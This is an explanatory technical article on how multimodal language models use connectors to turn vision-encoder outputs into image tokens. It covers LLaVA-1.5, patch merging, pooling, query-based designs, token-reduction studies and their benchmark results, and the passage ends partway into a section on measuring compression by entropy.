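# The vision-to-language connector in multimodal language models: how it compresses images and aligns them with text

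## How an image reaches a language model

A multimodal language model accepts images, and sometimes video or sound, as well as text. Developers usually build one from a vision encoder and a large language model that they already have. The encoder, a network trained on pictures, turns an image into a list of vectors, and the language model, trained on text, writes the answer. A much smaller network, the connector (many papers call it a projector), converts the encoder's vectors into vectors the language model can take as input. In a model of 7 billion parameters, the connector may hold only 0.3 per cent of the weights, but everything the language model receives about the image passes through it.

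That position raises the questions of how much of the image gets through and whether the output vectors resemble the ones the language model uses for words. Nearly all published measurements come from open models with about 3 to 13 billion parameters, which are small compared with the leading commercial systems. Many use LLaVA-1.5, a 2023 model with one of the simplest connectors.

### What a language model does with text

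A language model first splits text into tokens, words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. For each vocabulary entry it stores one vector, the word embedding. Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-VL, for instance, has a vocabulary of 151,646 entries according to the *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), and in its 7-billion-parameter version each embedding is a list of 3,584 numbers. The embedding of "bank" is the same in a sentence about rivers as in one about money.

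The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer an operation called attention lets every token's vector draw on the vectors of the tokens before it, and a small network then transforms each vector separately. The vector for one token after a given layer is its hidden state. Kitano, Nishida and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Vocabulary*, write the step from layer ℓ to the next as

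H(ℓ+1) = H(ℓ) + f(H(ℓ)),

so each layer adds something to the vector and does not replace it. A few layers in, the hidden state of "bank" does depend on the river. After the last layer the model converts the final hidden state into a probability for every vocabulary entry as the next token.

Comparing such vectors calls for a measure, and the usual one is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

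cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|).

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The vectors' lengths don't affect it, so (1, 2) and (2, 4) have a cosine similarity of 1.

### One image through LLaVA-1.5

*Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) built LLaVA-1.5 from the CLIP vision encoder and the Vicuna language model. The encoder is a Vision Transformer, which *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced. It cuts the image into square patches and treats them much as a language model treats tokens. An image of H × W pixels cut into patches of P × P pixels gives N = HW/P² patches. LLaVA-1.5 scales its input to 336 × 336 pixels and CLIP's patches are 14 pixels wide, giving 24 × 24 = 576 patches, each with 14 × 14 × 3 =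 588 colour values.

The encoder maps each patch to a vector of 1,024 numbers, adds information about its position, and runs all the vectors through 24 layers in which each patch's vector can take in information from any other. It outputs one patch embedding per square, which also contains information about the rest of the picture.

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million image–text pairs, with one encoder for images and another for text. In each batch of N pairs, training raises the cosine similarity of the N true pairs and lowers that of the N² − N mismatched ones. This contrastive training compares one vector for the whole image with one for the whole text, so it never compares individual patch embeddings with individual words.

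The connector comes next. It is a two-layer perceptron, meaning two weight matrices with a simple non-linear function (GELU) between them, and it acts on each patch embedding v separately:

image token = W₂ · GELU(W₁ · v).

W₁ turns 1,024 numbers into 4,096, the width of Vicuna's vectors in the 7-billion-parameter version, and W₂ turns those 4,096 into another 4,096. The sizes follow directly:

- W₁: 1,024 × 4,096 = 4,194,304 weights
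- W₂: 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 weights

Together that makes 20,971,520, matching the 21 million that Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) give in *Lost in Embeddings*. Constant offsets add about 8,000 more. *X-LLaVA* (2024) gives an output width of 5,120, the width of the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna, and the same calculation then comes to about 31 million.

| Stage | Vectors | Numbers in each | Total |
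|---|---|---|---|
| Patches of raw pixels | 576 | 588 | 338,688 |
| Patch embeddings (encoder output) | 576 | 1,024 | 589,824 |
| Image tokens (connector output) | 576 | 4,096 | 2,359,296 |

The total increases fourfold at the connector. This adds no information about the image, because the connector computes each image token from one patch embedding by a fixed rule.

The 576 image tokens then join the word embeddings of the user's text in a single sequence. With a question of 20 tokens, the language model processes 596 vectors, and its 32 layers compute hidden states for image and text tokens in the same way. In the standard format the image precedes the question, and no token can attend to later ones. Kitano and colleagues point out that the wording of the question therefore cannot change the hidden states of the image tokens.

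### How developers train the connector

The recipe most developers follow has two stages and dates from the first LLaVA, which Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) presented in *Visual Instruction Tuning*. In stage one they freeze the encoder and the language model, so that only the connector's weights can change, and train on images with captions. The signal is the caption loss. Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LatentLens*, write it as

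L = −Σ log p(yₜ | earlier tokens, image),

summed over the tokens yₜ of the caption. If the model gives the correct next token a probability of one half, that token costs 0.69; at one in a hundred it costs 4.6. The training algorithm traces the loss back through the frozen language model to the connector and adjusts the connector's weights so that the right caption becomes more probable. The first LLaVA used 595,000 image–caption pairs for this, and LLaVA-1.5 used 558,000.

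Stage two unfreezes the language model and trains it together with the connector on instructions: questions about images, requests for detailed descriptions, and problems that need some reasoning. The first LLaVA used 158,000 such examples, which a text-only GPT-4 wrote from captions and lists of object positions. LLaVA-1.5 used 665,000. The encoder stayed frozen in both stages. On eight A100 graphics processors, stage one took about six hours and stage two about twenty.

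A model can already describe images fairly well after stage one alone. In one example from the LLaVA-1.5 paper, the model correctly says after this stage that a man's shirt is yellow. Krojer and colleagues provide stronger evidence. They trained nine combinations of encoder and language model with everything frozen except a three-layer connector, and an automated judge gave the captions an average of 6.0 out of 10. Qwen2-VL-7B, a finished model of similar size, got 8.5. Combinations that used DINOv2, an encoder trained without any text, averaged only 4.4, so an encoder's earlier training with text seems to make the connector's task easier.

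It is less clear how much the connector contributes to the finished model. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of the field, attributes most of LLaVA's multimodal behaviour to the instruction training rather than the architecture. Stage two also makes the connector's contribution harder to measure, because once the language model's weights can change, a better fit between image tokens and text may come from either the connector or the language model.

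Some developers also train the encoder. Training for InternVL 2.5, described in *Expanding Performance Boundaries of Open-Source Multimodal Models* (2024), starts with the connector alone, optionally adds the encoder, and ends with the connector, encoder and language model together. Alibaba's team trained the Qwen2.5-VL encoder from scratch, first in the CLIP manner and later jointly with the rest of the model. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) reports that the encoder, connector and language model were all unfrozen in the later stages. In such models the patch embeddings have adapted to the language model, so a measurement taken across the connector does not mean quite the same thing as it does for LLaVA.

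### Where the design came from

The idea of feeding images to an already trained language model as if they were words goes back to a system called Frozen. In *Multimodal Few-Shot Learning with Frozen Language Models*, Tsimpoukelli, Menick and colleagues (2021) kept a 7-billion-parameter language model fixed and trained a vision encoder by passing gradients through it, using about three million captioned images. The encoder turned each image into two vectors the size of word embeddings. Frozen answered 29.5 per cent of questions on VQAv2, a benchmark of questions about photographs, without training on such questions. A control version trained with blacked-out images scored 26.2, so most of Frozen's score came from what the language model could guess without the image. When the team trained the language model's weights as well, the score fell to 24.0.

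*Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space* (2022) simplified the idea further by training a single linear layer between a pretrained image encoder and a pretrained language model. DeepMind's Flamingo, by Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues (2022), also froze both large models, but it used a module to reduce each image to 64 vectors and added new attention layers among the language model's own, which let text tokens attend to those vectors at many depths. Salesforce's BLIP-2, by Li, Li and colleagues (2023), went back to feeding the image in at the language model's input, using a 188-million-parameter network between the two models that passes on only 32 vectors per image.

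LLaVA, by contrast, used one matrix, without reducing the number of visual tokens. LLaVA-1.5 replaced the matrix with the two-layer version, which modestly improved scores in the paper's step-by-step comparison, from 26.3 to 27.8 on the MM-Vet benchmark and from 46.8 to 47.3 on GQA. The simple connector was attractive because it needed about 600,000 image–text pairs, while BLIP-2 had used 129 million.

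In November 2026, Kitano and colleagues still described the typical design as an encoder whose features enter the language model's input as image tokens. They studied it in LLaVA-1.5 and in the newer Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma-3-4B. Today's connectors differ mainly in how many image tokens they produce.

Image features can also enter at later layers of the language model, as they do in Flamingo's descendants. *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026) adapts LLaVA-1.5 so that features from every fourth layer of the encoder enter at every fourth layer of the language model. Other designs drop the separate encoder and let the language model process pixels directly. *The Hidden Evolution of Disguised Visual Context inside the VLM* (Suharitdamrong, Alex and colleagues, 2026) compared image tokens at the input with two ways of feeding features into later layers, using the same data and training recipe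 for language models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Tokens at the input did best overall, with the widest lead on video and on reading text in images. The researchers attribute this to image tokens in the sequence being able to attend to one another, which lets the model put together letters spread over several patches. Features fed into later layers cannot attend to one another in this way.

### The two jobs, and why one is not guaranteed

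Researchers credit the connector with condensing the image and aligning it with text. Condensing means discarding visual detail that the language model does not need. Some connectors, such as BLIP-2's, condense the image by outputting fewer vectors than they take in. LLaVA-1.5's connector keeps the number of vectors at 576 and makes each one longer, so any condensing must come from the vectors using fewer of the directions available to them. *Analyzing Fine-Grained Alignment and Enhancing Vision Understanding in Multimodal Language Models* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) argues that training does push the vectors into fewer directions.

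Alignment means that the image token for a patch showing a dog should end up close, in some sense, to the language model's vectors for "dog". *X-LLaVA* states the common view that the connector converts the image into a word-embedding format. There is no reason to expect alignment to happen by itself. CLIP's training depends only on cosine similarities, which stay the same if every image and text vector in its shared space is rotated in the same way, even though the individual numbers change. Those numbers therefore have no fixed meaning, and a second training run could arrange the same information quite differently. The language model's embeddings come from a separate training run on text, with its own arbitrary arrangement. Jiang and colleagues note that even if the two sets of vectors had the same length, nothing would guarantee a shared coordinate system.

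On an optimistic view, the mismatch may be only a difference in coordinates. *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space* starts from the hypothesis that image encoders and language models represent concepts in the same way up to a linear transformation. The "platonic representation hypothesis" holds that networks trained on different kinds of data are converging on similar measures of the distances between things. If so, a connector only needs to find the change of coordinates.

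The caption loss does not require image tokens to lie near word embeddings. The loss falls whenever the right caption becomes more probable, so image tokens far from every word embedding can work as long as the frozen layers respond to them with the right words. Language models do respond to such vectors. In prefix tuning, which Tsimpoukelli and colleagues describe as a close relative of their own method, researchers train input vectors to steer a language model's output, and those vectors need not correspond to any word.

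The designers of these systems disagreed from the start about whether training on captions is enough to align image features with text. Liu and colleagues wrote that stage one of training the first LLaVA lets the image features align with the language model's word embeddings. The BLIP-2 team held that generating captions was not enough, and trained its connector to match images with texts before attaching a language model. Jiang and colleagues give another reason to doubt that captions are enough. Captions are short and mention a few prominent things, so training on them does very little to align a patch showing the floor or a television cabinet with any word.

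## Connector designs and how far they cut the number of image tokens

LLaVA-1.5's language model has to process all 576 image tokens at every layer, which takes time. Song, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *EvoComp*, ran the 7-billion-parameter version on a smartphone. The language model took 853 milliseconds to read its input before it could start to answer, compared with 156 milliseconds when there were only 64 image tokens. Larger images make the problem worse, since doubling the width and height quadruples the number of patches.

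Many connectors therefore output fewer image tokens than the number of patch embeddings they take in. The token reduction ratio is the number of patch embeddings divided by the number of image tokens, and it is 1 for LLaVA-1.5. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *To Preserve or To Compress*, call connectors with a ratio of 1 "feature-preserving" and the others "feature-compressing". The term "feature-preserving" is slightly misleading, because a connector can lose detail inside each vector without dropping any vectors.

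### One image token per patch

The simplest connectors are the single matrix in the first LLaVA and the two-layer perceptron in LLaVA-1.5. Both process each patch separately, so the order of the image tokens matches the layout of the picture.

Any information loss must occur within the individual vectors. A single matrix that turns 1,024 numbers into 4,096 is exactly reversible if no input direction maps to zero. Training does not enforce this and can shrink some directions almost to zero. There is no such simple test for the two-layer version.

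Lin and colleagues trained models with a single-matrix connector and with a two-layer connector. At image sizes of 224 and 336 pixels, the two-layer connector did better on every group of tasks. At 448 pixels, the single matrix did about as well on questions about fine detail but much worse on the rest, especially reasoning. They suspect that one linear map has trouble supporting both perception and reasoning at high resolution.

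### Joining neighbouring patches

Neighbouring patches often show nearly the same thing, such as two pieces of the same sky, and most connectors that cut the token count combine neighbours. The patch merger in Qwen2.5-VL joins the four vectors in each 2 × 2 block of patches end to end and passes the result through a two-layer perceptron. Each patch embedding has 1,280 numbers, so the joined vector has 5,120, which the perceptron reduces to 3,584, the length of the language model's input vectors. The perceptron's two matrices, 5,120 × 5,120 and 5,120 × 3,584, hold 44.6 million weights, in line with the 45 million that Li and colleagues list in *Lost in Embeddings*. Many developers call the joining step pixel-shuffle or pixel-unshuffle.

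Joining the four vectors loses no information, because each keeps its own place in the longer vector. The perceptron can lose information when it reduces 5,120 numbers to 3,584. The language model also receives each square of 28 × 28 pixels as a single token, and on a scanned page such a square may contain several letters.

Average pooling is cruder. It replaces a block of n patch embeddings with their mean,

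pooled vector = (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ) / n,

and a linear layer or perceptron then maps the mean to the language model's width. Pooling has no weights to train. It also discards the arrangement inside the block. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) average to (0.5, 0.5), and so do the same two vectors swapped, and so do two identical vectors of (0.5, 0.5). The real loss is smaller than this example suggests, because the encoder adds position information to each patch and the average may retain traces of it.

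The C-Abstractor, from the 2024 model Honeybee, puts convolutional layers before and after the pooling step. A convolution computes each output as a weighted sum over a small neighbourhood, with trained weights for each position, so the connector can learn which local patterns to keep before it averages. The C-Abstractor has a moderate number of weights, and Lin and colleagues expected it to preserve local detail well but to be weaker at capturing the picture as a whole.

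### Learned queries

Query-based connectors do not combine neighbours at all. The best known are BLIP-2's Q-Former and the resampler, which Flamingo used. The designer picks a number of output tokens, say 64, and training produces 64 vectors called queries, which are the same for every image. Each query computes a matching score with every patch, and a softmax function turns the scores into weights that sum to 1. The output for query i is the weighted sum

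output i = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ · Vⱼ,

where Vⱼ is a transformed version of patch embedding j and Aᵢⱼ is the weight that query i gives it. With 576 patches and 64 queries, A is a table of 64 × 576 weights. A query that puts all its weight on one patch copies that patch, and one that spreads its weight evenly returns the average of the whole picture.

This gives each output token access to the entire image, which in theory makes the design more flexible than pooling. But the outputs no longer form a grid, so it is hard to tell from their order where things are in the image. A blank wall also gets as many tokens as a page of small print. The connector is large too. Li and colleagues count 743 million weights in the connector of Idefics2, an open 8-billion-parameter model, compared with 21 million in LLaVA's.

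*VLZip* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides each image's tokens into chunks and applies the same learned queries to every chunk, so the number of output tokens grows with the image and each token belongs to a known region. *MS-Resampler* (2026) also keeps learned queries and was tested on the LLaVA-1.5 recipe.

Alibaba instead moved away from query-based connectors. The first Qwen-VL resized every image to 448 × 448 pixels and used a cross-attention adapter, a query-based connector, to produce a fixed number of tokens. According to *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026), Qwen2-VL replaced the adapter with the 2 × 2 patch merger and accepted images of different sizes, and both Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL kept the merger.

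### What the ratio counts

Li and colleagues give the sizes on both sides of the connector for three models, so we can compare the number of vectors with the number of values they contain.

| Model | Connector | Into the connector | Out of the connector | Token reduction ratio | Total numbers, in → out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | Two-layer perceptron | 576 × 1,024 | 576 × 4,096 | 1× | 589,824 → 2,359,296 (4 times more) |
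| Qwen2.5-VL | 2 × 2 patch merger | 576 × 1,280 | 144 × 3,584 | 4× | 737,280 → 516,096 (1.4 times fewer) |
| Idefics2 | Query-based resampler | 576 × 1,152 | 64 × 4,096 | 9× | 663,552 → 262,144 (2.5 times fewer) |

The reductions are much smaller in the last column, because each image token has more dimensions than a patch embedding. Qwen2.5-VL's connector outputs a quarter as many vectors as it receives, but 70 per cent as many numbers.

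"Compression" can therefore mean reducing the number of tokens, which determines the amount of computation, or reducing the total count of numbers in the output, which limits how much information it could hold. A connector can also compress by crowding its vectors into fewer directions, which researchers measure with entropy. Or it can lose information about the image, so that even a second network trained to reconstruct the patch embeddings cannot recover them. These need not occur together, since a connector could lose little information while cutting the number of tokens ninefold, if the patches were redundant, or lose a good deal while keeping every token.

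### Ratios in recent models

Connectors now commonly merge four image features into one token. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a two-layer perceptron that does this for each 2 × 2 block of features. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), which describes a model built to run on users' own devices, reports the same ratio, with a 448 × 448 image reduced from 1,024 patches to 256 tokens. *Youtu-Parsing-Omni* (2026) also merges 2 × 2 blocks and reports that this loses almost nothing, since adjacent patches are highly redundant. The model in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) merges larger blocks of 3 × 3.

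Some connectors cut the number of image tokens sixteenfold. Google's Gemma 3 averages the 4,096 patch embeddings of an 896 × 896 image down to 256 and then applies one linear layer, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). *A Modern Multimodal Assistant on a 6 GB 2011 GPU* (2026) describes how the small model MiniCPM-V-4.6 merges 2 × 2 blocks twice, reducing 1,024 patches to 64 tokens.

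| Model | How it cuts the count | Ratio | Described in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | Merges 2 × 2 blocks | 4× | *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | Joins 2 × 2 blocks | 4× | *Muse Glimmer 30B* |
| Youtu-Parsing-Omni | Joins 2 × 2 blocks | 4× | *Youtu-Parsing-Omni* |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Joins 3 × 3 blocks | 9× | *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* |
| Gemma 3 | Averages 4 × 4 blocks | 16× | *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* |
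| MiniCPM-V-4.6 | Merges 2 × 2 blocks twice | 16× | *A Modern Multimodal Assistant on a 6 GB 2011 GPU* |

The ratio in the last row depends on where one starts counting. MiniCPM-V-4.6 merges vectors twice, first inside the vision encoder, after layer 6 of 27, and again at the end. The encoder therefore outputs 256 vectors, and the connector itself reduces their number by a factor of 4. The image tokens are also short, at 1,024 numbers each. The total amount of numbers falls about eighteenfold, from 1,179,648 in the encoder's early layers (1,024 vectors of 1,152 numbers) to 65,536 in the 64 image tokens.

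Developers can also reduce the number of image tokens without a connector by using bigger patches. *NeoMME* (2026) describes a model that has no separate vision encoder or merging step and takes in patches of 32 × 32 pixels, which gives about a quarter as many tokens as patches of 16 × 16.

A connector with a high compression ratio can still output many tokens if the model accepts large images. Muse Glimmer passes on up to 4,096 tokens per image, about seven times as many as LLaVA-1.5. DeepSeek's ninefold reduction lets its model take images up to about 1,344 × 1,344 pixels.

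The language model can also receive more image information than the token count suggests. Qwen3-VL uses DeepStack, which adds features from several layers of the vision encoder to the hidden states at several layers of the language model. According to *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (2026), Qwen's added features sit on the same grid as the ordinary image tokens, so the language model receives more information through the same number of positions. Zhang and colleagues' system works similarly, with separate compressed vectors for every layer.

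### What a fourfold cut costs

Lin and colleagues ran one of the clearest comparisons of connector designs, changing only the connector. They used LLaVA-1.5's training data and CLIP encoder, with Llama 2 as the language model. To save computing, they trained the language model with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. They sorted the questions in MMBench, a broad multiple-choice test, into three groups. Coarse-grained questions concern the whole image, such as its style or scene. Fine-grained questions concern details, such as locating an object or reading text. The third group tests reasoning, such as working out what an object is for.

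At 336 × 336 pixels the scores were as follows.

| Connector | Image tokens | Coarse | Fine | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer perceptron | 576 | 75.4 | 66.4 | 59.8 |
| C-Abstractor | 144 | 74.1 | 63.1 | 59.4 |
| Average pooling | 144 | 74.5 | 59.4 | 58.6 |
| Q-Former | 144 | 68.0 | 54.1 | 57.3 |

Pooling and the C-Abstractor each lost about one point on coarse questions and about one or less on reasoning. On fine-grained questions, pooling lost seven points, the C-Abstractor three and the Q-Former twelve. The Q-Former also did worse than the other two on coarse and reasoning questions. Reasoning scores varied little across the connectors, perhaps because those questions depend more on the language model than on the image.

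The C-Abstractor cut the first stage of training from 3.6 hours to 1.2 and the second from 11.9 to 8.0. Reducing the tokens from 144 to 64 made only a slight further difference to the scores.

At 448 × 448 pixels, the perceptron outputs 1,024 tokens, about 7 times as many as the connectors that output 144. Even with this compression, pooling scored 64.8 on fine-grained questions, only 1.3 points below the perceptron's 66.1. Pooling had improved with the higher resolution, while the perceptron had not. Lin and colleagues attribute the perceptron's lack of improvement to diminishing returns and too little training data. They had also adapted an encoder made for 336-pixel images to the larger size. The C-Abstractor's fine-grained score fell slightly with the same increase in resolution, from 63.1 to 62.6, so some of these differences may be noise.

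Yao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *DeCo*, investigated why query-based connectors do badly. They gave models an image with a correct description and traced each word back to the patches it depended on. The tracing combines attention weights with their gradients and carries the result from layer to layer. The gradients measure how much a change in each weight would alter the word's score. This produces one map from words to image tokens and another from image tokens to patches, and multiplying them gives the relevance of each patch to each word. For example, suppose the word "remote" draws 0.8 of its relevance from token A, which depends only on patch 5, and 0.2 from token B, which depends equally on patches 5 and 9. Patch 5 then gets 0.9 and patch 9 gets 0.1.

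One example image shows several remote controls, one of which has purple and red buttons. In the model with one token per patch, the relevance map highlighted the correct remote. A Q-Former with 64 queries produced tokens that corresponded to remotes, buttons, control panels and the background, but several were near-duplicates and none corresponded specifically to the purple and red buttons. With the Q-Former, the final relevance map highlighted the wrong place.

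From such cases, Yao and colleagues argued that these systems perform a "double abstraction". The Q-Former first reduces the patches to a limited set of concepts, before the language model has processed the question. The language model then extracts what the question needs from that set and cannot recover anything the Q-Former dropped. Training the Q-Former to do this well also takes more resources and adds complexity, although the language model can already extract concepts from patches by itself. They proposed that the connector reduce the number of tokens by simple average pooling and leave all the interpretation to the language model.

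The maps are weaker evidence than they look. They come from a small number of images, and they trace where a word's relevance flows, which is not the same as what a vector contains. Since each patch embedding also carries information about the rest of the picture, a token could encode the colour of a button without drawing mainly on that button's patch. The benchmark scores are more convincing. Yao and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 with different connectors, all but the first cutting 576 tokens to 144:

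| Connector | Image tokens | VQAv2 | POPE | TextVQA | RefCOCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token per patch | 576 | 74.9 | 86.8 | 58.4 | 46.9 |
| Average pooling | 144 | 74.0 | 85.9 | 56.2 | 43.4 |
| C-Abstractor | 144 | 70.9 | 84.5 | 55.9 | 40.6 |
| Q-Former | 144 | 65.6 | 79.0 | 50.7 | 15.1 |

VQAv2 consists of general questions about photographs, and POPE consists of questions about whether a given object is present. TextVQA requires reading text in a photograph, and RefCOCO requires drawing a box around an object that a phrase describes. Pooling lowered the score by about 1 per cent on VQAv2 and POPE, 4 per cent on TextVQA and 7 per cent on RefCOCO. The Q-Former lowered the RefCOCO score by two thirds, as expected for a connector that does not preserve the image's layout.

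Both studies found the Q-Former the worst choice under LLaVA-1.5's training recipe, with the largest losses in locating things and reading text. Their results differ on whether pooling or the C-Abstractor is better at fine detail. Both used about 1.2 million training examples, which is little for a query-based design. Lin and colleagues note that InstructBLIP, a successor of BLIP-2, trained its Q-Former on 130 million. Yao and colleagues concede that the choice of connector may hardly matter with plentiful data, and that pooling will blur fine detail at high compression ratios. Even after training Qwen-VL's query-based connector on 1.4 billion examples, Alibaba switched to the patch merger.

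Improving the merging step can make up for some of the loss. *Rethinking Sequence Compression with Test-time Regression* (2026) replaces the joining of neighbouring patches with a small regression. The model fits this regression afresh for each block of four or nine patches to summarise the block in one vector. In tests with Qwen3-VL's encoder and a 4-billion-parameter language model, the best version with 3 × 3 blocks averaged 54.85 across several benchmarks, while the standard merger with 2 × 2 blocks averaged 54.93 using more than twice as many tokens.

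### Cutting further with learned selection and reconstruction

Other researchers in 2026 have added a second compression step to models that already have a connector. Song and colleagues place a small network after the connector that picks which image tokens to keep, based on the tokens and the user's question. To create training labels, they search for the best subset of tokens for each example. They form each candidate subset by grouping image tokens that share the same nearest word embedding and keeping one from each group. They start with 48 random candidates, run the language model with each, and keep the 12 with which it best predicts the correct answer. They then combine and alter those 12 to make new candidates, and repeat the process for ten rounds. The network learns to predict the best subsets in one pass.

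*VisCo* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the language model itself to compress the image. It appends a few learned vectors, called memory tokens, after the image tokens. Every token can attend to earlier ones, so the memory tokens collect information from the whole image as they pass through the layers. The system then discards the image tokens and answers questions from the memory tokens alone.

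In *Bottlenecked Semantic Compression by Representation Reconstruction*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) use reconstruction to decide which image patches to keep. Learned queries first collect information from all the patch embeddings into a handful of summary tokens, usually eight. A small decoder then reconstructs each patch embedding from the summary and the patch's position. Patches that it reconstructs well are redundant and can be dropped. The connector receives the summary tokens and the patches that the decoder reconstructed worst, so unusual details are more likely to survive.

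| Method | Model | Image tokens | Ratio | Score retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 576 → 192 | 3× | 98.7% |
| | | 576 → 128 | 4.5× | 97.8% |
| | | 576 → 64 | 9× | 94.9% |
| | LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 2,880 → 160 | 18× | 92.1% |
| Zheng and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 576 → 32 | 18× | 91.8% |
| | | 576 → 1 | 576× | 85.3% |
| | Qwen2-VL-7B | 144 → 36 | 4× | 92.9% |
| | | 144 → 18 | 8× | 90.4% |
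| Tang and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-13B | 95% removed | 20× | 88.7% |

The rows for different methods are not exactly comparable, because the first two groups each averaged over six benchmarks, with only four in common, and the last figure comes from a single test built from VQAv2. Zheng and colleagues start after Qwen2-VL's patch merger has cut the number of tokens fourfold, so their 36 tokens are a sixteenfold reduction from the original patches.

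The single token behind the 85 per cent score holds much more than one vector. For each memory token, Zheng and colleagues store, at every layer, the two vectors that later tokens use when they attend to it. In LLaVA-1.5-7B that is 32 layers × 2 vectors × 4,096 numbers, or 262,144 numbers, as many as Idefics2's connector outputs in 64 tokens. When the researchers passed on only the final outputs of 36 memory tokens in a 2-billion-parameter model, the score on the question-answering benchmark GQA dropped from 61.1 to 51.8.

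Results also vary a lot between benchmarks, which the averages don't show. At 64 tokens, one of Song and colleagues' six benchmark scores rose, from 50.0 to 52.7 on VizWiz, a set of questions that blind people asked about their own photographs. Excluding VizWiz lowers the average retained score from 94.9 to 92.8 per cent. In Zheng and colleagues' results, Qwen2-VL-7B with 36 tokens lost 3 per cent of its GQA score but 28 per cent of its MM-Vet score. MM-Vet's questions call for free-form answers and often combine skills such as reading text and arithmetic.

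Retained scores also overstate how much of the image survives, because a language model can get part of the score without seeing the picture, as the Frozen experiment with blacked-out images showed. Tang and colleagues' method scored 70.9 on VQAv2 with 95 per cent of the tokens removed, down from 80.0 with all of them. Keeping a random 5 per cent scored 69.8, higher than several published selection methods. Random selection probably does so well because each patch embedding already contains information about its surroundings. Average pooling scored only 61.5 at this ratio, which supports Yao and colleagues' warning about it.

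### Tasks that survive and tasks that suffer

In Tang and colleagues' VQAv2 results, accuracy fell from 93.3 to 86.9 on yes-or-no questions and from 62.2 to 50.8 on questions with a number for an answer, typically counting. On MME, another benchmark, the perception score fell from 1,531 with all 576 tokens to 1,519 with 263, 1,404 with 64 and 1,352 with 32. The cognition score, which covers tasks such as commonsense reasoning, stayed close to its initial 295 and was 288 with 32 tokens.

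Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Using the Right Benchmark*, measured the same divide over a wider range of ratios. They used Qwen2-VL-7B, which accepts images of any size, so they could cut the number of tokens by shrinking the image. Shrinking both sides by a factor D divides the number of tokens by D². The ratios below don't include the model's own fourfold merging.

| Reduction | POPE | GQA | MMBench | OCRBench | ChartQA |
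|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4 | 62.3 | 78.9 | 80.7 | 81.6 |
| 4× | 86.2 | 59.2 | 75.0 | 64.9 | 65.0 |
| 9× | 82.9 | 55.5 | 69.0 | 48.8 | 24.8 |
| 16× | 79.5 | 52.6 | 66.4 | 40.3 | 12.7 |
| 25× | 78.8 | 50.1 | 62.0 | 32.3 | 11.7 |
| 100× | 72.8 | 43.5 | 51.6 | 13.2 | 12.1 |

OCRBench tests reading text in images, and ChartQA asks questions about charts. With a ninefold reduction in image tokens, the model kept 94 per cent of its score on POPE but only 30 per cent on ChartQA. Even a fourfold reduction lowered the scores on both text-heavy tests by about a fifth. The POPE score held up partly because the test uses yes-or-no questions, so a model that sees nothing can still get about half of them right.

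Liao and colleagues compared this crude shrinking with four published methods that select or merge tokens by their content. Averaged over eight benchmarks at the fourfold reduction, shrinking kept 91 per cent of the original performance, while the four methods kept 83 to 85 per cent. The methods did better on charts at higher ratios. With a ninefold reduction, the best of them scored 48.4 on ChartQA, against 24.8 for shrinking, perhaps because a chart is mostly empty and a selective method can keep its labels at full resolution. On OCRBench at the same ratio, shrinking still scored higher, 48.8 to 41.0.

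The researchers concluded that most questions in general benchmarks can be answered from a blurry picture. To check, they split the questions into those the model answered correctly from the shrunken image and those it got wrong. At the fourfold reduction, the four selection methods got 85 to 87 per cent of the first group right but 50 to 54 per cent of the second. An average over a general benchmark mixes the two groups and mostly reflects the easy one. The scores that Song and colleagues and Zheng and colleagues obtained on LLaVA-1.5 may have the same problem, since their tests include five of the eight benchmarks on which shrinking did well. Neither team could run the shrinking comparison on LLaVA-1.5, because it resizes every picture to 336 × 336 pixels.

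The amount of the scene each image token covers matters for small text and exact positions, as does the compression ratio. In LLaVA-1.5, each token covers a 14-pixel square of a 336-pixel image, which gives 576 tokens. A connector with 2 × 2 merging also outputs 576 tokens for the same image at 672 pixels. Each token still covers the same part of the scene but combines four patches that show it in more detail. Lin and colleagues' pooling result fits this: fine-grained scores rose from 59.4 to 64.8 when the image grew from 336 to 448 pixels and the count stayed at 144 tokens. The C-Abstractor and the Q-Former did not gain from the same change, so a sharper image helps only if the connector can pass the extra detail on.

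## Measuring compression by the spread of the vectors

LLaVA-1.5's connector outputs as many vectors as it takes in, so counting them cannot show whether it compresses the image. In a NeurIPS 2025 paper, Jiang and colleagues instead measured how many directions the vectors spread across before and after the connector, and concluded that it significantly compresses visual information.

### From vectors to a number of directions

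The researchers took 100 photographs from COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes, and ran them through LLaVA-1.5's CLIP encoder. At 576 patches per photograph this gives 57,600 patch embeddings of 1,024 numbers each. From a set of n vectors they computed the matrix

C = (v₁v₁ᵀ + v₂v₂ᵀ + … + vₙvₙᵀ) / n

and divided it by its trace, the sum of its diagonal entries. The eigenvalues λ of the result add up to 1. Each one belongs to one of a set of perpendicular directions, and it is the share of the vectors' total squared length that lies along that direction. The measure is the von Neumann entropy of these shares:

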